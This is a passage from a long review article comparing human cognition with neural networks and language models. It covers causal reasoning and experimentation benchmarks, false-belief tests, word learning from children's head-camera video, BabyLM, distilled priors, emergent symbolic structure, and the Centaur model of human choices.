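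The researchers then removed the description of the causal relationships and the background conditions. The questions have no definite answer without this information, but the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When the researchers also removed necessary probabilities, the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" reliably turned a model's correct answer into a wrong one.

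Leading models also scored between 49% and 52% on CounterBench, a similar benchmark from another group. The random forest scored 79% on it after training only on CLADDER, so CounterBench evidently contains surface patterns too, and the models' low scores are not a reliable measure of causal reasoning either. High scores on CLADDER are therefore poor evidence that models reason causally, but they are not evidence that models cannot. The collider results do not depend on CLADDER scores.

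The deficit may partly reflect a lack of suitable training. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had language models write causal systems as small computer programs with meaningless variable names. The programs can compute the effect of any intervention, and what would have happened in a past case if something had been different. Training models on these answers, without changing their architecture, improved their performance on medical problems absent from the training and on outside benchmarks.

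### Choosing what to change

Lake and colleagues were interested in learners that construct causal models, and a learner often has to decide for itself which experiments to run. Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *ACED*, put language models in charge of simulated systems, such as a greenhouse or a data centre, whose output had dropped. A model had 15 experiments to work out which of about 25 controls would restore it. The researchers assigned the role of each control at random, so background knowledge was no guide. They scored the recommended fix by

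(output with the fix − output with no fix) / (output with the best fix − output with no fix).

A fix had to score at least 0.9. If output is 60 with no fix and 100 with the best one, a fix that raises it to 95 scores 35/40, or 0.875, and fails. To pass overall, the model also had to give a mostly correct account of the causes.

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed in 43% of cases, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in fewer than 4%. Several of these models did very well on a companion test that told them which causal relationship to investigate, but they had more trouble deciding what to try. Claude Opus 5.5 tested a relevant control on its own in only 59% of its investigations. GPT-6 Astra did so in 94%, but often missed the right dose or a second control it needed. When there were two independent causes, no model found an adequate fix more than 6% of the time.

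GPT-6 Astra found a good fix in 53% of cases, only slightly more often than a short script that tested controls in order of their correlation with output, which found one in 51%. But there are no human scores for comparison, and the standard set-up shows a model only its latest result and its own notes. With the full history, GPT-6 Astra's pass rate rose from 41% in one run to 56%, much as preserving a model's reasoning raised scores on ARC-AGI-3.

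Experiments with children suggest another way to study the same ability. A "blicket detector" is a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. The learner has to find out which objects are blickets, and whether one is enough to light the machine or two are needed together. Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026), in *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, cite evidence that language models readily learn the rule when any one blicket is enough but tend to fail when two are needed. Adults have a similar bias that young children lack.

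The researchers, most of them at the company Amigo AI, then changed the rule partway through the task. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with a structured plan of investigation. They noticed the change more reliably when a second program prompted them to consider whether a rule that used to work had stopped working. Because this prompt gave the agents the idea they needed, the experiment suggests that a model can use a new kind of hypothesis once it has one, but that the agents were weaker at realising they needed one.

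### Infants, networks and other people's goals

The Baby Intuitions Benchmark, introduced by Kanishk Gandhi, Gala Stojnić, Lake and Moira Dillon in 2021, extends the infant method to agents. Its short films show, from above, a simple shape moving across a grid towards objects. In one task the shape repeatedly goes to the same one of two objects, and then the objects swap places. An observer who thinks the shape wants that object will expect it to go to the object's new location, while one who has only learned the movement will expect it to go to the old location.

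In 2023 Stojnić and colleagues showed 11-month-old infants films of a shape moving around a grid, and compared their expectations with the predictions of three neural networks trained on thousands of similar films. The training films showed some elements of the test separately, such as moving around the grid and choosing between nearby objects, and the test combined them. The infants expected the shape to pursue objects rather than locations, and to take efficient routes. The networks' predictions did not follow the same pattern, and in particular did not reliably distinguish a preference for an object from a preference for a place.

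This result does not apply to all networks. In 2024 Matteo Bortoletto and colleagues reported large improvements with a network that represents a scene as objects and relations. In 2022 Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had already achieved near-perfect accuracy on most of the tasks with a model based on inverse planning. Both designs have some of the structure that Lake and colleagues recommended. The benchmark results support the view that this structure helps, but they do not test whether broad training on text and video could replace it.

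Schulze Buschoff and colleagues gave language models a related problem. An astronaut crosses different terrains to collect packages, and an observer has to infer from the route how tiring each terrain is and how valuable each package is. The models' ratings were only weakly related to people's. Some models had difficulty even counting the packages, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure was in psychological reasoning.

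### False beliefs in language models

Language models do far better when someone describes the situation in words. In a classic test, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She can't see inside, so she should believe it contains chocolate. Michal Kosinski gave language models 40 tasks of this general type. To pass a task, a model had to answer correctly in all eight versions of the story, including some where the person's belief was true. A model that guessed between two answers each time would pass about one task in 256. GPT-4 passed 75%, about as many as six-year-old children.

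Ullman, Lake's co-author, had shown in 2023 that such success could be fragile. He made the bag transparent, so that Sam could see the popcorn, and a version of GPT-3.5 still answered that she believed the bag held chocolate. Changes like this distinguish reasoning about what Sam can see from recognising a familiar puzzle, as the third block distinguished the two ways of judging towers.

A control can also reveal an ability that the original test missed. In 2024, James Strachan and colleagues compared language models with 1,907 people. GPT-4 matched or outperformed people on tests of false beliefs, indirect requests and misdirection. It did badly at recognising a faux pas, in which someone says something hurtful without realising it. GPT-4 did well when the researchers instead asked which explanation was more likely, rather than whether the speaker knew. Its earlier errors came from avoiding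 answers that the story did not state outright.

Yuling Gu and colleagues found a more serious gap in the same year. In one of their stories, a shopper picks up a closed tin of crisps that have gone mouldy. GPT-4o nearly always answered correctly that the shopper did not know about the mould. A shopper who does not know about the mould will pay for the tin, but GPT-4o predicted this only about half the time. Reminding it of its earlier answer removed most of these errors. GPT-4o could infer a belief but did not reliably use it to predict an action, and predicting actions is the main purpose of a model of agents.

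Newer models have replaced all those tested in these studies, so the scores do not measure the systems of late 2026. The stories and their altered versions have been on the web for years, so a correct answer about the transparent bag is much less informative now than it was in 2023. A good current test would use new stories and include questions about what the characters will do as well as what they believe.

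### Word meaning and text statistics

A network that learns about objects, causes and people mostly from text may not know what the words mean. In *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2021), Lake and Gregory Murphy argued that language models were good at predicting which words people consider similar, but that a speaker should also be able to use words to describe a scene, express their own goals and beliefs, respond to instructions, form new combinations of concepts, and change their beliefs about the world. They thought words can be used in these ways because they are linked to concepts, the same mental models that people use to see, act and plan, and that a model that had learned only which words occur together lacked those links.

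The argument's account of what networks could do soon became outdated. Late-2026 models describe pictures, carry out long instructions and combine concepts in new ways. They can also revise what they treat as true when a user corrects them, although the change usually lasts only as long as the correction stays in their input. It is much harder to judge whether they choose words to express goals of their own. Training rewards them for completing tasks, and people disagree about whether that gives them anything like a desire.

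The claim that text is not enough has held up better, though not completely. Raja Marjieh and colleagues found that language models' judgements about the similarity of colours and musical notes reproduce the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, so some of the structure of perception is evidently present in the way people write. But in 2025 Qihui Xu and colleagues compared models with people on about 4,400 words and found that the models' ratings matched people's least on how words relate to the senses and to bodily movement. Models also trained on images came closer to people on visual properties. Lake and Murphy had recommended this kind of grounding, and developers have largely adopted it. Lake and Murphy also suggested that systems need a more human-like conceptual basis, which depends on the same evidence as the rest of the diagnostic claim.

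### Competence and transfer in each domain

Networks that learn about physical objects from video have performed competently in simple scenes, but they have transferred little of what they learned to cluttered scenes or to cases where a familiar movement becomes impossible. Lake and colleagues' doubts about PhysNet apply to these networks too. There is less evidence about general-purpose models, and their success in unfamiliar games suggests that some of their trouble with physical scenes comes from perception.

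The 2016 claim needs the most revision where it concerns causal reasoning. Language models can apply a causal model they are given, even when the names in it are meaningless, and with training they can do so in new subjects. They are much less reliable at discovering a causal model by experiment, especially one with more than one cause.

The language models of 2023 and 2024 were competent on written stories about agents, but this competence transferred unevenly to altered stories. The networks that Stojnić and colleagues compared with infants showed neither competence nor transfer on the task about preferences. The results described here don't establish how well the leading models of late 2026 transfer what they know about beliefs and goals.

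## How much experience each learner is allowed

A network that does worse than people on a test may learn in an inferior way, or it may have had less to learn from. A reviewer of Lake and colleagues' article raised this problem before publication. The problem affects every comparison of learning speed between people and machines. It also raises the question of whether a network could acquire the ingredients from the experience a child has, which experiments can address.

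### The reviewer's objection and the reply

A reviewer suggested, in Lake and colleagues' paraphrase, that people and the DQN "may be better seen as solving different tasks." A person who plays Frostbite has already spent years on problems that overlap with it and often knows useful things about the game before the first move, while the DQN starts from nothing. Comparing their hours of practice without accounting for this is like crediting talent when a Spanish speaker learns Italian faster than a Korean speaker.

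Lake and colleagues agreed with the objection and called it another way of making their own point. They wrote that people never start from scratch, and "that is the secret to their success". Building a human-like machine therefore requires finding out what prior knowledge people have and where it comes from.

This answer is reasonable, but it changes what the comparison shows. If people learn Frostbite quickly because of what they already know, their speed is not evidence of a better method of learning. It also does not show what form their knowledge takes, since a large stock of loosely connected habits might also give a player a head start. The argument becomes harder to refute too, because a slow network confirms that prior knowledge matters and a fast one may have learned the ingredients. Evidence could still refute Lake and colleagues' suggestion that a conventional network would gain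 much less from the same experience than a learner with causal, compositional models.

Lake and colleagues cited an early test of whether experience with some games helps a network learn others. Emilio Parisotto and colleagues' Actor-Mimic network first learned 13 Atari games by imitating expert networks, with about 18.5 hours of play on each. It then learned new games faster, reaching in one or two million frames scores that took an untrained DQN four or five million. That cut roughly 20 hours of play to about seven. Lake and colleagues found, anecdotally, that people still reached such scores in a few minutes. The earlier training helped the network but didn't close the gap, though 240 hours of Atari is far less experience than a person brings to a new game.

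### Ways of counting experience

The DQN had almost 500 times as much experience of Frostbite as the professional gamer, but far less experience overall. A 25-year-old who is awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 146,000 hours, nearly 160 times as long as the DQN played. Most of those hours have nothing to do with video games. But Dubey's experiments suggest that the most useful knowledge in a new game is very general, so it is hard to say which hours to leave out of the comparison.

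Some advocates of deep learning also count evolution as an immense "pretraining" phase, which would make the human total larger still. But evolution differs from training on data. Animals do not pass their memories to their offspring, and everything evolution passes on must fit into a genome of about three billion letters, or at most 750 megabytes, which also has to specify the rest of the body. In a commentary on Lake and colleagues' article, Dileep George of the company Vicarious added that evolution worked with proteins and cells that already obeyed the physics of the world they were adapting to, so some assumptions about that world were built in. He concluded that evolving intelligence in a computer without such assumptions might be much harder than evolving it in nature was.

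The designer's knowledge is the easiest to overlook, because it has no natural unit. As the debate about autonomy showed, BPL's designers built in knowledge of strokes, and AlphaGo's built in features of Go. Learners also differ in how much computation they use. Nikolaus Kriegeskorte and Robert Mok of the Medical Research Council in Cambridge noted that models like BPL need realistically little data but unrealistically large amounts of computation.

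The Go program AlphaGo first trained on 28.4 million positions from 160,000 games between human experts. It then played 30 million games against itself, and its developers repeated this training several times against increasingly strong versions of the program. By the time it played Lee Sedol, it had in effect learned from 100 million games or more. Lee had probably played about 50,000 games in his life, so AlphaGo had learned from at least 2,000 times as many.

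Lee's total leaves out the games he studied and the lessons he took, and AlphaGo's leaves out its engineers' knowledge of Go. Neither omission is likely to explain a 2,000-fold difference. Lake and colleagues therefore proposed a harder goal, a program that reaches professional level from 50,000 games. They also noted that a beginner with just a few games of experience can beat someone who has only learned the rules.

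The difference is larger for language. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites an estimate from Gilkerson and colleagues that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 20 to 70 million by the age of ten. Current language models typically train on trillions of words, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (2026). At 5 million words a year, a child would need 200,000 years to hear one trillion.

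The two totals are not directly comparable, however. A language model learns chemistry, law and several programming languages, a range of knowledge no ten-year-old has. The child gets much more than words, because it sees and handles the things people talk about, and people answer when it speaks.

### Learning words from a child's head camera

The most direct way to equalise experience is to record a child's and give it to a network. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong, Lake and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of video from a camera that one child had worn on its head. One part of the network turns a video frame into a list of numbers v, and another turns the words an adult said at that moment into a list u. Training makes lists that belong together more similar than lists that do not. For frame i, it raises

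exp(vᵢ · uᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(vᵢ · uⱼ / τ),

where the sum runs over all the utterances in a batch and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the network distinguishes them. If the right utterance has a scaled similarity of 2 and three others have 0, the fraction is e²/(e² + 3), or 71%. No single frame shows what "ball" means, but over many frames the word goes together with balls more often than with anything else. Psychologists call this cross-situational learning.

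The network's image-processing part had already trained on the same child's video, without labels. Emin Orhan and Lake used this kind of training to test how much a network can learn about seeing from a child's viewpoint without strong built-in assumptions. The resulting features were good enough to support word learning. Given a word and four frames, the combined network chose the right frame 61.6% of the time. CLIP, a much more powerful general-purpose model, scored only 66.7% on the same test, so some of the frames must be hard for any system. The network trained on the child's video did only modestly on pictures from other sources.

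Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, then used about 500 hours of automatically transcribed video from three children. They trained separate networks for each child, and all did better than chance. Results were weakest for a child whose recordings often caught the parents discussing something out of view. More data from the first child helped only a little. Accuracy on the original test reached 63.2% with about 3.5 times as much data as the original network had.

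Frank, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences*, used much more data, 2,441 hours from 48 children. They also varied how the visual part of the network had been trained. The table gives the main results of all three studies. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in every test.

| Training data | Test | Correct |
|---|---|---|
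| 61 hours, one child | 22 categories, same child's video | 61.6% |
| Three children, trained separately | 41 categories, each child's own video | 51%, 49%, 43% |
| 2,441 hours, with vision trained on internet images | 60 objects, stock photographs | 81.6% |
| The same, using only utterances about something visible | 60 objects, stock photographs | 88.8% |

The high scores in the last two rows depend on a vision network trained on about 1.7 billion images from the internet. When Frank and colleagues used vision networks trained only on the children's video, accuracy was far lower, though still above chance. Both kinds of network could sort the test photographs into categories almost perfectly, but they differed in how well they supported word learning in cluttered family homes.

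The last row shows that most of the speech was of little use to the network. An automatic check found that only about 10% of utterances referred to something visible in the matching frame, and human ratings suggested about 16%. Removing the utterances that didn't match improved the network's accuracy, which fell sharply when the matching ones were removed instead. Toddlers can find the useful moments themselves because they notice what a speaker is attending to, an ability that is part of intuitive psychology.

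Children also learn on a different schedule. Frank and colleagues assumed 4,000 waking hours a year, so their whole dataset amounts to about seven months of experience. A one-year-old has had more than that and recognises few of the test words, whereas the networks began to learn from small amounts of data. In their second year, children improve far more steeply than the networks. Learning-to-learn, in which each word makes the next one easier, could explain this, but Frank and colleagues mention other possible causes, including better memory, attention and social understanding.

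These experiments count against the view that a child needs special linguistic knowledge to learn its first nouns. They give less support to the idea that a child's experience is enough for everything, because the best results relied on visual abilities that were not learned from any child's video. Frank and colleagues leave open whether children learn to see this well or partly inherit the ability. The networks also had much less experience than a child in some respects, since 61 hours is less than 2% of a year's waking time. But more video of the same kind may not help much, since extra video made little difference in Su and colleagues' tests of intuitive physics.

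### The BabyLM competition

BabyLM, an annual competition that began in 2023, limits language models to a child-sized amount of text. One track allows 10 million words and another allows 100 million. By the estimate above, a child hears 10 million words in one and a half to five years, and fewer than 100 million by the age of ten. According to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), models may go through the text up to ten times, with no limit on computation.

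Much of the scoring uses pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, such as "Who will the judge and the spy visit?" and "Who will the judge visit the spy and?" A model is right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

In the first round, changes to the architecture, training objective and text preparation produced the most consistent gains, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). Only one entry gained significantly from a curriculum, a planned order of training material. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that performance depended strongly on the amount of computation, even with the number of words fixed. Making good use of images also remained a challenge for the models, though a child looking at a dog while someone names it seems to have no such difficulty.

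*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) announced the latest BabyLM round, which added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the best English grammar score in that track was 80.75% in early May, compared with 50% for guessing. A network can therefore learn a good deal of grammar without training on trillions of words.

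The kind of training text makes the comparison with children less exact. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of the first round's text was the kind a child might encounter, and the rest came from sources such as Wikipedia. Edman and Fraser note in *Qwenfant* (2026) that some child-like text has lowered scores on the standard tests. Their own entry, which ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it, was trained on text that a large language model had summarised and translated. This helped raise its score 11 points above their baseline.

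Edman and Fraser's network stays within the word limit, but the model that prepared its text had trained on far more words. Adults also simplify their speech for children, so such help is not obviously unfair, but the word count leaves out part of the experience behind the result. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes the task as a shared way to study learning from restricted input, which need not be "a complete simulation of a child". Children, by contrast, learn from continuous sound without hearing everything ten times, and they use what they learn to ask for things.

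### Distilling a prior into a network

If children learn quickly because they start with the right inductive biases, a network with similar biases should need less data. McCoy and Griffiths (2023), in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, tested this idea in three steps:

1. Define a prior over simple artificial languages. One such language consists of AB, ABAB, ABABAB and so on, much as English can keep adding phrases in "the vase on the table in the library". Languages with short definitions have a higher probability.
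2. Draw thousands of languages from this prior, and sample strings from each.
3. Use meta-learning to find starting weights from which a network can learn any such language from a few strings.

They then tested the network on 56 artificial languages that were new to it. It needed about as many examples as a Bayesian model with the prior built in, while the same network with ordinary starting weights needed about ten times as many. It also took at most two and a half minutes per language, whereas the Bayesian model took between a minute and seven days.

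The speed let McCoy and Griffiths try real English, which was beyond the Bayesian model. They used 8.5 million words that parents had spoken to their children, which is between one and four years of a child's input. Perplexity measures how uncertain a network is about the next word, and a score of 20 means it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. The distilled prior lowered perplexity only from 19.75 to 19.67 with all the data, but from 57.4 to 51.2 with one thirty-second of the data and a much smaller network.

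This is how a prior should behave, since it matters most when evidence is scarce. The prior also helped with sentences that nest one phrase inside another, which resemble the artificial languages. When McCoy and Griffiths excluded those sentences from one set of grammatical pairs, both networks were correct about 73% of the time. English speakers reliably learn such rules, including some for which they hear almost no direct evidence.

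Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, dispute that the network has a Bayesian prior at all. A prior keeps influencing a learner throughout its training, whereas good starting weights only affect where it begins. When they trained the network for longer than McCoy and Griffiths had, its predictions for new strings got worse in all 56 languages. They also tested a language in which a run of As must be followed by the same number of Bs. After 1,000 examples with up to 16 As, the network ended strings correctly only up to 38 As. The Bayesian model had learned the rule itself, so it would be right at any length.

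McCoy and Griffiths' score had missed this failure because it considered only the 25 most frequent strings. The criticism undermines the claim that the network matches the Bayesian model, but 38 is more than twice the longest example, so the network had learned more than a list of examples. The benefit with small amounts of English also stands. McCoy and Griffiths do not claim that people acquire their biases this way. Their method tests how a given prior would affect a learner, and someone still has to choose the prior.

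### Learning from examples in the prompt

The reviewer's objection applies in reverse to large language models. When a person and a current model both get three examples of a new task, the model has already read trillions of words, far more than the person has. It can often do the task from those examples alone. The best systems of late 2026 also learn the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in as few actions as people do. The gap between people and machines in learning from few examples, central to Lake and colleagues' case in 2016, has narrowed greatly and has closed on some tests.

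In 2017 Hansen and colleagues proposed meta-learning on tasks common in human culture, such as "follow written instructions" and "incorporate comments from a teacher". Developers now train language models on much the same tasks. Lake and colleagues argued that a learner needs a head start, so they cannot fairly object that these models have had one, though they can ask how much experience it required.

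One way to answer is to spread the cost over all the tasks the prior serves:

experience per task = E/T + k,

where E is the experience that went into the prior, T the number of tasks and k the experience needed for each new one. Suppose that E is a trillion words and k is 100. If people use the model for a million tasks, each costs about a million words, or a few months of a child's listening. If they use it for a billion tasks, each costs 1,100 words. Developers can copy a trained model as often as they like, so for engineering purposes an expensive prior may be a bargain.

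A child's prior can come only from its genes, the few million words it hears a year, and whatever else it sees and does. McCoy and Griffiths consider systems like ChatGPT poor models of a child's starting point because nobody is born knowing English. The success of these systems shows that gradient descent can produce a prior that supports fast learning, but not that a child's experience would be enough to produce one.

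No child-scale experiment has yet given a network the equivalent of several full years of a child's experience, including sight, sound, touch, its own actions and people who respond to them. If a generic network trained only on that experience then learned new letters and games as quickly as a child, that would be strong evidence against Lake and colleagues' 2017 prediction about gradient descent.

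## What passing a human-like test shows

If a network trained only on a child's experience learned new letters and games as quickly as a child, it would still be unclear whether it learned in the same way. People tend to draw conclusions that a test score alone doesn't support. They may infer that people don't need symbols because a machine succeeded without them, or that a machine isn't really intelligent because it failed at something people find easy.

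### The argument from ability to symbols

For decades, much of the evidence that people think in symbols came from their ability to combine familiar ideas, produce entirely new sentences, and learn rules from a few examples. Symbolic models could do these things, while neural networks mostly could not. Griffiths and colleagues, who include Lake, argue that these abilities no longer favour symbols as an account of how people think, because neural networks now show them to a comparable degree when judged by the standards researchers apply to people.

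On novelty, Griffiths and colleagues cite a finding that about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 produced had a grammatical structure found in none of its training sentences. GPT-2 is a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. Networks often fail on very long inputs, but people also lose track of sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased bit died". Linguists usually blame memory for this, and Griffiths and colleagues suggest that some of the networks' failures may be excused for the same reason. Memory doesn't excuse all of them, since the MLC network failed on a chain of only three steps.

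Griffiths and colleagues do not claim that AI systems match people in coherence, truthfulness or inductive biases. They also consider symbolic systems important, which describe the problems minds have to solve and generate much of the data that networks train on.

Lake has partly changed his position. The article cites meta-trained networks as evidence of learned compositionality, which he and his co-authors thought unlikely in 2017. But he did not insist on symbols then either, and the article still holds that infants have strong biases towards tracking objects and inferring causes. It also leaves the rest of the 2017 prediction, about intuitive physics and intuitive psychology, unchanged.

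### Levels of analysis

The argument relies on three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished in 1982. At the computational level, researchers ask what problem a system solves and what the ideal solution is. At the algorithmic level, they ask which representations and steps the system uses, and at the implementation level, they ask how physical parts carry out those steps. In Marr's example, aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, while feathers, muscles and bones explain how they do it.

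Two systems can be identical at the computational level and different below it. Suppose two people add up the whole numbers from 1 to 100. One adds them in turn, which takes 99 additions. The other multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both get 5,050, and they would also agree on any other range that starts at 1. To tell the methods apart, an observer has to measure something else, such as errors or time. Skipping a number makes the first person's answer too low by at most 100, while forgetting to halve makes the second person's too high by 5,050. Going up to 200 takes the first person about twice as long, but the second hardly any longer.

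Griffiths and colleagues place symbolic systems at the computational level and argue that networks give an increasingly complete account of the algorithmic level. Their argument that behaviour consistent with symbols doesn't prove there are symbols in the head is more convincing than their claim about networks. If different algorithms can give the same answers, a network's success doesn't show that people think like networks either.

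The positive claim needs evidence like the timing and errors in the addition example, and some exists. People depart from strict rules, and meta-trained networks capture the variety of their answers better than purely symbolic models do. World knowledge also interferes when both people and language models judge whether an argument is logically valid. Griffiths and colleagues call for much more work of this kind, with tests that compare people and machines fairly on reaction times and confidence as well as accuracy.

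### The case for a language of thought

The opposing view is the language-of-thought hypothesis, which Fodor made famous in 1975. It holds that at least some thinking uses representations with a structure like that of sentences. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, characterise such representations by six properties that tend to occur together:

- They consist of separate parts.
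- A part stays the same whatever role it fills, as "Mary" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John".
- They apply predicates to things, as a sentence does.
- They include logical operators, such as "not" and "or".
- Many different kinds of inference can use them.
- Their content can be abstract.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues do not appear to have answered Griffiths and colleagues directly, but their survey suggests a reply. It covers perception, infants, animals, social psychology and models of how adults learn concepts. Infants and animals have not trained on computer code or mathematics, and animals have no human language. If infants and animals have representations with these properties, the fact that a network acquired similar abilities from human text does little to explain why.

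Researchers also disagree about whether people's thoughts have these properties. Lupyan (2023), in *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, examined three of them (separate parts, independence from roles, and logical operators) and argued that the language-of-thought hypothesis predicts human cognition poorly in each case. He thinks the hypothesis describes how human cognition ought to work.

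Piccinini (2025), in *Neural Hardware for the Language of Thought*, approaches the question through neuroscience. He adds a level that Marr left out, the architecture, which consists of the components that process representations, such as a computer's processor and memory. Defenders of the language of thought hypothesis often say that facts about neurons concern only implementation. Piccinini answers that an algorithm can run only on a suitable architecture, so these facts help show which algorithms the brain could be using.

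Piccinini rejects Fodor's version of the language-of-thought hypothesis, in which the brain processes digital symbols much as an ordinary computer does. He accepts a version that is close to inner speech. In his version, some neural representations mirror part of the structure of natural language, but they are not digital, and the way the brain processes them depends on more than their grammar. This is much narrower than the version Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend. If Piccinini is right, their evidence from infants and animals needs another explanation.

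### Symbolic structure inside networks

Defenders of symbols can also question whether the successful networks really lack them. Fodor and Pylyshyn had allowed for networks that implement a symbolic system, and McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, found evidence that many networks do something like this. Thomas McCoy is also one of the authors of *Whither symbols*, and another member of the team is Smolensky, whose method of combining patterns for words and roles they used as follows:

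1. Record the list of numbers with which a network represents each of many inputs.
2. Fit a formula that builds a similar list from symbols: W(Σ fᵢ ⊗ rᵢ) + b. Here fᵢ is the pattern for an item, rᵢ the pattern for its position, and W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result.
3. Give the formula's lists to the rest of the network in place of its own, and check whether its answers change.

The answers changed little or not at all, both in small networks that manipulated lists and in large language models. The researchers found such structure in all seven language models they examined, and studied one in detail on arithmetic, logic, computer code and language. The researchers could also edit the representations. When the input was "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject to the object, and the model behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. A formula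 fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still worked for such sentences.

If networks succeed because they have learned symbolic structure, their success is no longer evidence against symbols in the mind and may even be evidence for them. McCoy and colleagues suggest that such structure is important for intelligent behaviour. But the formula replaces only the part of the network that builds the representation. The network's later stages still turn that representation into an answer, and these may not follow rules. Griffiths and colleagues mention a set of components that works out who receives a drink in a sentence about John and Mary. Unlike a general symbolic rule, it fails after small changes to the syntax.

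### Centaur

A model called Centaur has become a test case for how much matching human behaviour can prove. Binz, Akata and many colleagues, including Griffiths, describe it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They started with Llama 3.1, an open language model with 70 billion weights, added 0.15% more weights, and trained only the new ones. They trained them on written transcripts of 160 psychological experiments, with more than 60,000 participants and 10 million choices.

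The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. They used the same logarithmic score as in meta-learning, but with the sign reversed, so lower is better. Centaur averaged 0.44, established cognitive models 0.56, and Llama without the extra training 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities of 64%, 57% and 56% for the choice a participant actually made. Centaur beat the cognitive model in all but one of the experiments that had one.

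Centaur also handled some changes to the tasks in its training data. It was trained on a two-step task about spaceships and planets, and it still predicted people's choices well when the story was about magic carpets instead. When Centaur played the two-step task itself, it used model-free, model-based and mixed strategies across runs, much as people do. Its internal activity also predicted brain recordings better than Llama's did.

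Jeffrey Bowers, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, thinks a match between a model's behaviour and people's proves very little. *Researchers claim their AI model simulates the human mind* (O'Grady, 2025) reports that Bowers and his colleagues got the model, Centaur, to recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly remember about seven. They could also prompt it to respond in one millisecond. Bowers compares people and Centaur to an analogue and a digital clock, which can show the same time although they work differently. In *Centaur: A model without a theory* (2025), he and his colleagues add that even a model that passed such tests might teach psychologists nothing, because a model can predict behaviour without explaining it.

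Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, call Centaur a step towards a "unified model of behavior *sans* cognition". In their view, a theory of the mind has to exclude some results. No serious theory of memory allows people to remember long lists better than short ones, but Centaur's method could fit such data as easily as real data. The criticism of the method is fair, though the finished model is somewhat specific to human behavior. In a set of economic games, it predicted people's responses with 64% accuracy, but its accuracy was only 35% for an artificial agent with matched statistics.

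Centaur may also be predicting choices without using information about the task. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (2025) reports a test on four tasks where Centaur had done especially well. When the researchers removed the instructions, or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J, Centaur still beat the cognitive models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when it was given only the participant's earlier choices. It did better with the original instructions, so it does use them to some extent.

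A simple habit can explain part of Centaur's advantage over cognitive models. If people repeat their previous choice 80% of the time in a task with two options, a predictor based only on that habit has an average negative log-likelihood of 0.50, without using any information about the task. Cognitive models often leave such habits out. Centaur's better predictions therefore show that people's choices contain regularities these models miss, but not that Centaur has found the regularities that matter to a theory.

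Centaur can still help psychologists find an explanation. In one experiment, people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and consult the most reliable expert only to break a tie. Binz and colleagues then looked at choices that Centaur predicted well and this rule did not. In these cases, people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings but the support of a more reliable expert. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two strategies. The resulting model fitted people's choices as well as Centaur did and, unlike Centaur, is short enough to read and test.

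Binz and colleagues themselves say the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory. Griffiths and colleagues also caution that training a language model on human choices doesn't guarantee any insight into cognition.

### A famous proof and easy questions

Machines can do extraordinary things without learning as people do. In the month that Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) reported that leading models still make mistakes on questions such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them.

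Their benchmark has 544 questions in 136 families, each made up of one question and three close variants, for example with different names or a different layout. At least three out of four people had solved the original question, and at least one of the models that the researchers tried while writing each question had failed it. The best five models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single attempt. A stricter measure requires a model to answer all four versions correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers. By this measure the five models averaged 85.8%, and the best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%.

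Part of this drop is simple arithmetic. A model that was right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The actual figure is much higher because the best models answer most questions correctly every time, and their errors cluster on a few.

The benchmark also doesn't show that people are more reliable. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly without calculators or other tools, but nobody tested them repeatedly or on the variants. If their errors were random, they would get 16 in a row right only about 21% of the time. Their errors probably cluster too, so the true figure is unknown.

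The clearest difference between people and models is which questions are hard for them. Across all the questions the researchers first considered, people did worst on mathematical and step-by-step problems (76%) and best on visual ones (84%). On the final set, the models scored 98% on the mathematical group and 83% on the visual one. Over 19 narrower types of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Selecting questions that models had failed may exaggerate this contrast, but *HumanSightBench* (2026) also reports consistent weaknesses in models on 2,876 visual questions chosen to be easy for people.

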